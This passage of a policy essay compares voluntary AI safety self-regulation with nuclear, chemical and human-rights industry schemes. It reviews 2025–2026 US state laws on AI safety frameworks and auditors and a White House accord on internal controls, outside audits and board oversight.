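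Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* describes a surprising success for self-regulation. But the book covers only one industry, and nearly every operator joined INPO, so nobody can compare members with non-members as King and Lenox did. The NRC also changed after the accident, and a history can't show how much of the improvement was due to INPO and how much to the NRC. When a presidential commission considered a similar institute for offshore drilling after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, its co-chairman said the institute would have to add to strong federal regulation, not replace it (Claims Journal (2010)).

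Like the nuclear operators, the leading AI developers are few, and an accident at one could bring restrictions on all. The Frontier Model Forum could copy INPO's closed ranking, for example by having outside evaluators grade each member's protection of model weights and present the results to the chief executives. INPO was also small enough for this to work, with 27 members according to NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*.

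The differences between the nuclear and AI industries are more important. Regulation limited competition between nuclear operators, so they could share lessons and inspectors without helping a rival take their customers. AI companies compete for the same customers and staff, and an engineer from Google who inspected OpenAI would see valuable secrets. No law makes one AI developer pay for another's accident. Most importantly, INPO could go to a regulator with the power to close a plant, whereas an evaluator who finds a serious problem at an AI company may have no comparable regulator to tell.

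### Forty initiatives with civil society at the table

Industry ran Responsible Care and INPO. In multistakeholder initiatives, civil society also helps run the scheme, which one might expect to make companies more accountable. In *Not Fit-for-Purpose* (2020), the non-profit MSI Integrity examined forty initiatives that set standards affecting human rights. It looked at what the standards covered, how the initiatives checked compliance and handled complaints, and what evidence there was of any effect on people's rights.

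The Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Rethinking MSIs* describes ten years of research into multi-stakeholder initiatives (MSIs), which concluded that the "grand experiment has failed". The research found that MSIs were not effective at holding companies to account, protecting people from abuse or helping victims get redress, but that they could be important places for learning, dialogue and building trust.

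That conclusion is an overall judgement, not one based on a measured difference between companies inside and outside the initiatives. Harvard Human Rights Clinic's *Rethinking MSIs*, a reply to the report, points out that the events of 2020 exposed fatal weaknesses in national and global governance. Governments don't always protect people either, so the failure of an initiative doesn't show that a law would have succeeded.

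MSI Integrity judged the forty initiatives inadequate, even though all of them had a governing body with several kinds of stakeholder, international standards, and some way of assuring outsiders that members complied, such as monitoring or a complaints procedure. The Partnership on AI's guidance on releasing models came from a similar mix of groups, but it has no comparable way to check whether a particular developer complies.

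Monitoring may be easier in AI than in human rights. Many human rights initiatives have to track conditions at farms, mines and factories across several countries, whereas a few companies train most of the leading models, so a handful of well-placed evaluators could check much more of what matters. Redress would be harder, because a person harmed by a downloaded model may never find out which model it was.

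### From company policies to state laws

US states have begun to turn parts of the voluntary safety policies into law.

| Law | Main requirement | Status in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | Large developers publish and follow a safety framework, and report serious incidents | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers publish a safety framework and report incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
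| Illinois' SB 315 | Large developers commission an independent audit every year | Enacted; audits start in 2028 |
| California's AB 1405 | Auditors register with the state and meet rules on independence | Enacted; registration becomes compulsory in 2029 |
| California's SB 813 | The state designates expert auditors who apply | Enacted; criteria due by May 2027 |

SB 53 draws heavily on the voluntary policies. It requires a developer's framework to cover capability thresholds, safeguards, protection of unreleased weights, use of outside assessors and internal governance. The developer must also explain how it incorporates national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices", according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), which summarises existing law alongside the newer bill. This gives informal practices some legal weight, so whoever refines them also influences what regulators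 expect.

But SB 53 doesn't require developers to say when they would halt a release or stop development, although most of the voluntary policies that METR compared did say this. The law also lets developers write their own thresholds. A company that breaks its framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, but one that weakens its framework only has to publish the new version and justify the change. This gives developers a reason to promise less, and a law that penalized Anthropic for breaking its framework wouldn't have stopped it from withdrawing its pledge to pause.

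In 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill broader than SB 53, saying that it applied strict standards based on a model's size without adequately considering whether the model was used in high-risk settings. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 the following year, but technology trade groups opposed both it and New York's RAISE Act, sponsored by state legislators Alex Bores and Andrew Gounardes. Illinois' SB 315 requires outside audits, which SB 53 does not, but the first audit isn't due until 2028.

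### California's rules for auditors

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. The laws regulate AI auditors, but neither requires an AI company to commission an audit. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, said that industry couldn't be expected to "grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

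AB 1405 covers audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. An auditor can't take a job if a financial or other interest would likely impair its objectivity, and it can't evaluate its own earlier work. It also can't assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, had major responsibility at the company for the subject of the audit. The auditor has to report the audit's limits and whether the company followed its own safety standards. The state can remove auditors from its register if they break the rules.

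Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that under SB 813, auditors with proven expertise in AI risks can apply to become "independent verification organizations". They must report each year on their methods and any funding that could affect their independence. If someone sues a company over harm from a model, an audit under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. That gives companies a modest reason to commission an audit, and gives insurers and investors a reason to ask whether they have.

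An early version of SB 813 would have presumed that a developer had taken reasonable care if an approved private body had certified its model. This would have given developers a strong incentive to get certified, but also to look for the most lenient certifier, and it would have made it harder for people harmed by the model to prove their case. Legislators removed the presumption from the bill.

They also removed a proposed standards commission. As of June 2026, the bill gave it seven members: two from businesses, an academic, a representative of civil society, a representative of workers, the head of the state's accountancy board and the attorney general, or their delegates. This would have given civil society and workers a vote on AI auditing standards, which they have rarely had elsewhere. The final law puts a state agency in charge and requires it to consult working groups, so most of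 these groups can only advise.

The policy group Fathom sponsored SB 813, AI safety groups supported it, and technology trade associations opposed it (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026)). Fathom's own polls found that Americans trusted independent experts most, a convenient result for a group that wants the state to accredit such experts. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, feared California would create a separate regime while national and international standards were still developing. OpenAI announced its support for both bills on the day Newsom signed them.

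Nine days later, Newsom ordered state officials to move faster. Mondaq reports that the agency must publish its criteria for expert auditors by 1 May 2027, but gives both May and December of that year as the date for opening the registry. Newsom also asked for recommendations by 16 November on two measures that neither law requires: placing these auditors inside AI companies and a government-verified "kill switch" for the most advanced models.

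### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes its four "layers of controls and audits".

1. *Internal controls.* Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and ensures that they don't hack into systems.
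2. *An internal team.* The team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. *An outside auditor or evaluator.* It independently assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended".
4. *A board committee.* Independent directors receive reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and make sure that the company acts on them.

Many companies already had some of the internal controls, so the main gains are the outside auditor and a direct route from the auditor to the board. The AI Evaluator Forum had asked for such a route earlier that month. But an auditor who asks whether controls work as intended may not ask whether they are good enough. A company with a weak filter that works as designed could pass the audit, much as a chemical company could satisfy Responsible Care while setting itself easy targets.

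The accord doesn't name a common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The companies will instead meet regularly to set standards and best practices. This lets developers lead in refining the rules for their own audits and guarantees no place for academics or civil society. Microsoft and Amazon didn't sign, and neither did any Chinese developer.

Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord creates no new legal requirements. A company that broke it would risk bad publicity and the president's displeasure. That displeasure could matter to companies that want government contracts or favourable policies, but it depends on what the president wants at the time, so it is less predictable than a fixed penalty.

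The signatories have since agreed on some deadlines. On 3 December, officials met representatives of all six companies, and the White House announced that each company would form its internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026 (CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*). The companies committed to having minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have a board committee review compliance by then. Deadlines make it easier to catch a company that does nothing, but they don't ensure that an auditor is independent or has enough access. The White House didn't say in its announcement whether the public would see any audits.

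OpenAI linked its four November agreements with outside assessors to the accord, so the promise has already led to some work. But OpenAI itself negotiated the assessors' access under those agreements. California's independence rules also wouldn't automatically apply to an auditor hired under the accord, because AB 1405 covers only audits of controls needed to comply with state law.

### When to legislate

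Legislators who act early may require a practice that turns out to be bad. Anthropic's original three-month interval between evaluations, for example, led to rushed tests. If a law had set that interval in 2023, every developer might have had to keep rushing tests until legislators changed it. Several states could also require different versions of the same immature practice, which is close to the Business Software Alliance's objection.

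In 2024 Anthropic expected outside testing to become a legal requirement, but thought that industry, government and academia should first build prototypes and learn from them. By June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted binding rules. In an essay quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, he argued that the risks were "clearly here" and compared advanced models to aeroplanes. He wanted qualified third parties to test the models for four kinds of risk, and the government to be able to block or reverse a release. A large company may find such rules easier to meet than a small rival would, so Anthropic's support doesn't prove they are well designed, though Anthropic would also have to obey them.

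Waiting to legislate has drawbacks even if voluntary practices improve in the meantime. Responsible Care took more than ten years to add third-party verification, while the most capable AI models change substantially within months. A voluntary period may also work badly if companies don't expect a law to follow. King found that effective programmes use pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation to discipline their members. The accord says "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", but it sets no date or condition for doing so.

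Legislators can already require developers to publish their policies, report incidents and give qualified evaluators access, because these duties don't depend on knowing the best test for biological risk. The tests and thresholds need more frequent revision, so a public body could update them after hearing from researchers, companies and affected groups. Anthropic's June proposal similarly combines a fixed duty with some flexibility. Developers would have to engage an independent evaluator within six months of the law's enactment, and the evaluator would publish its view of the developer's risk report, including whether the developer was right to remove information.

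The case for acting early is strongest for open weights. A government could order a company to switch off a hosted model, but it can't recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded, so any legal check on them has to happen before release.
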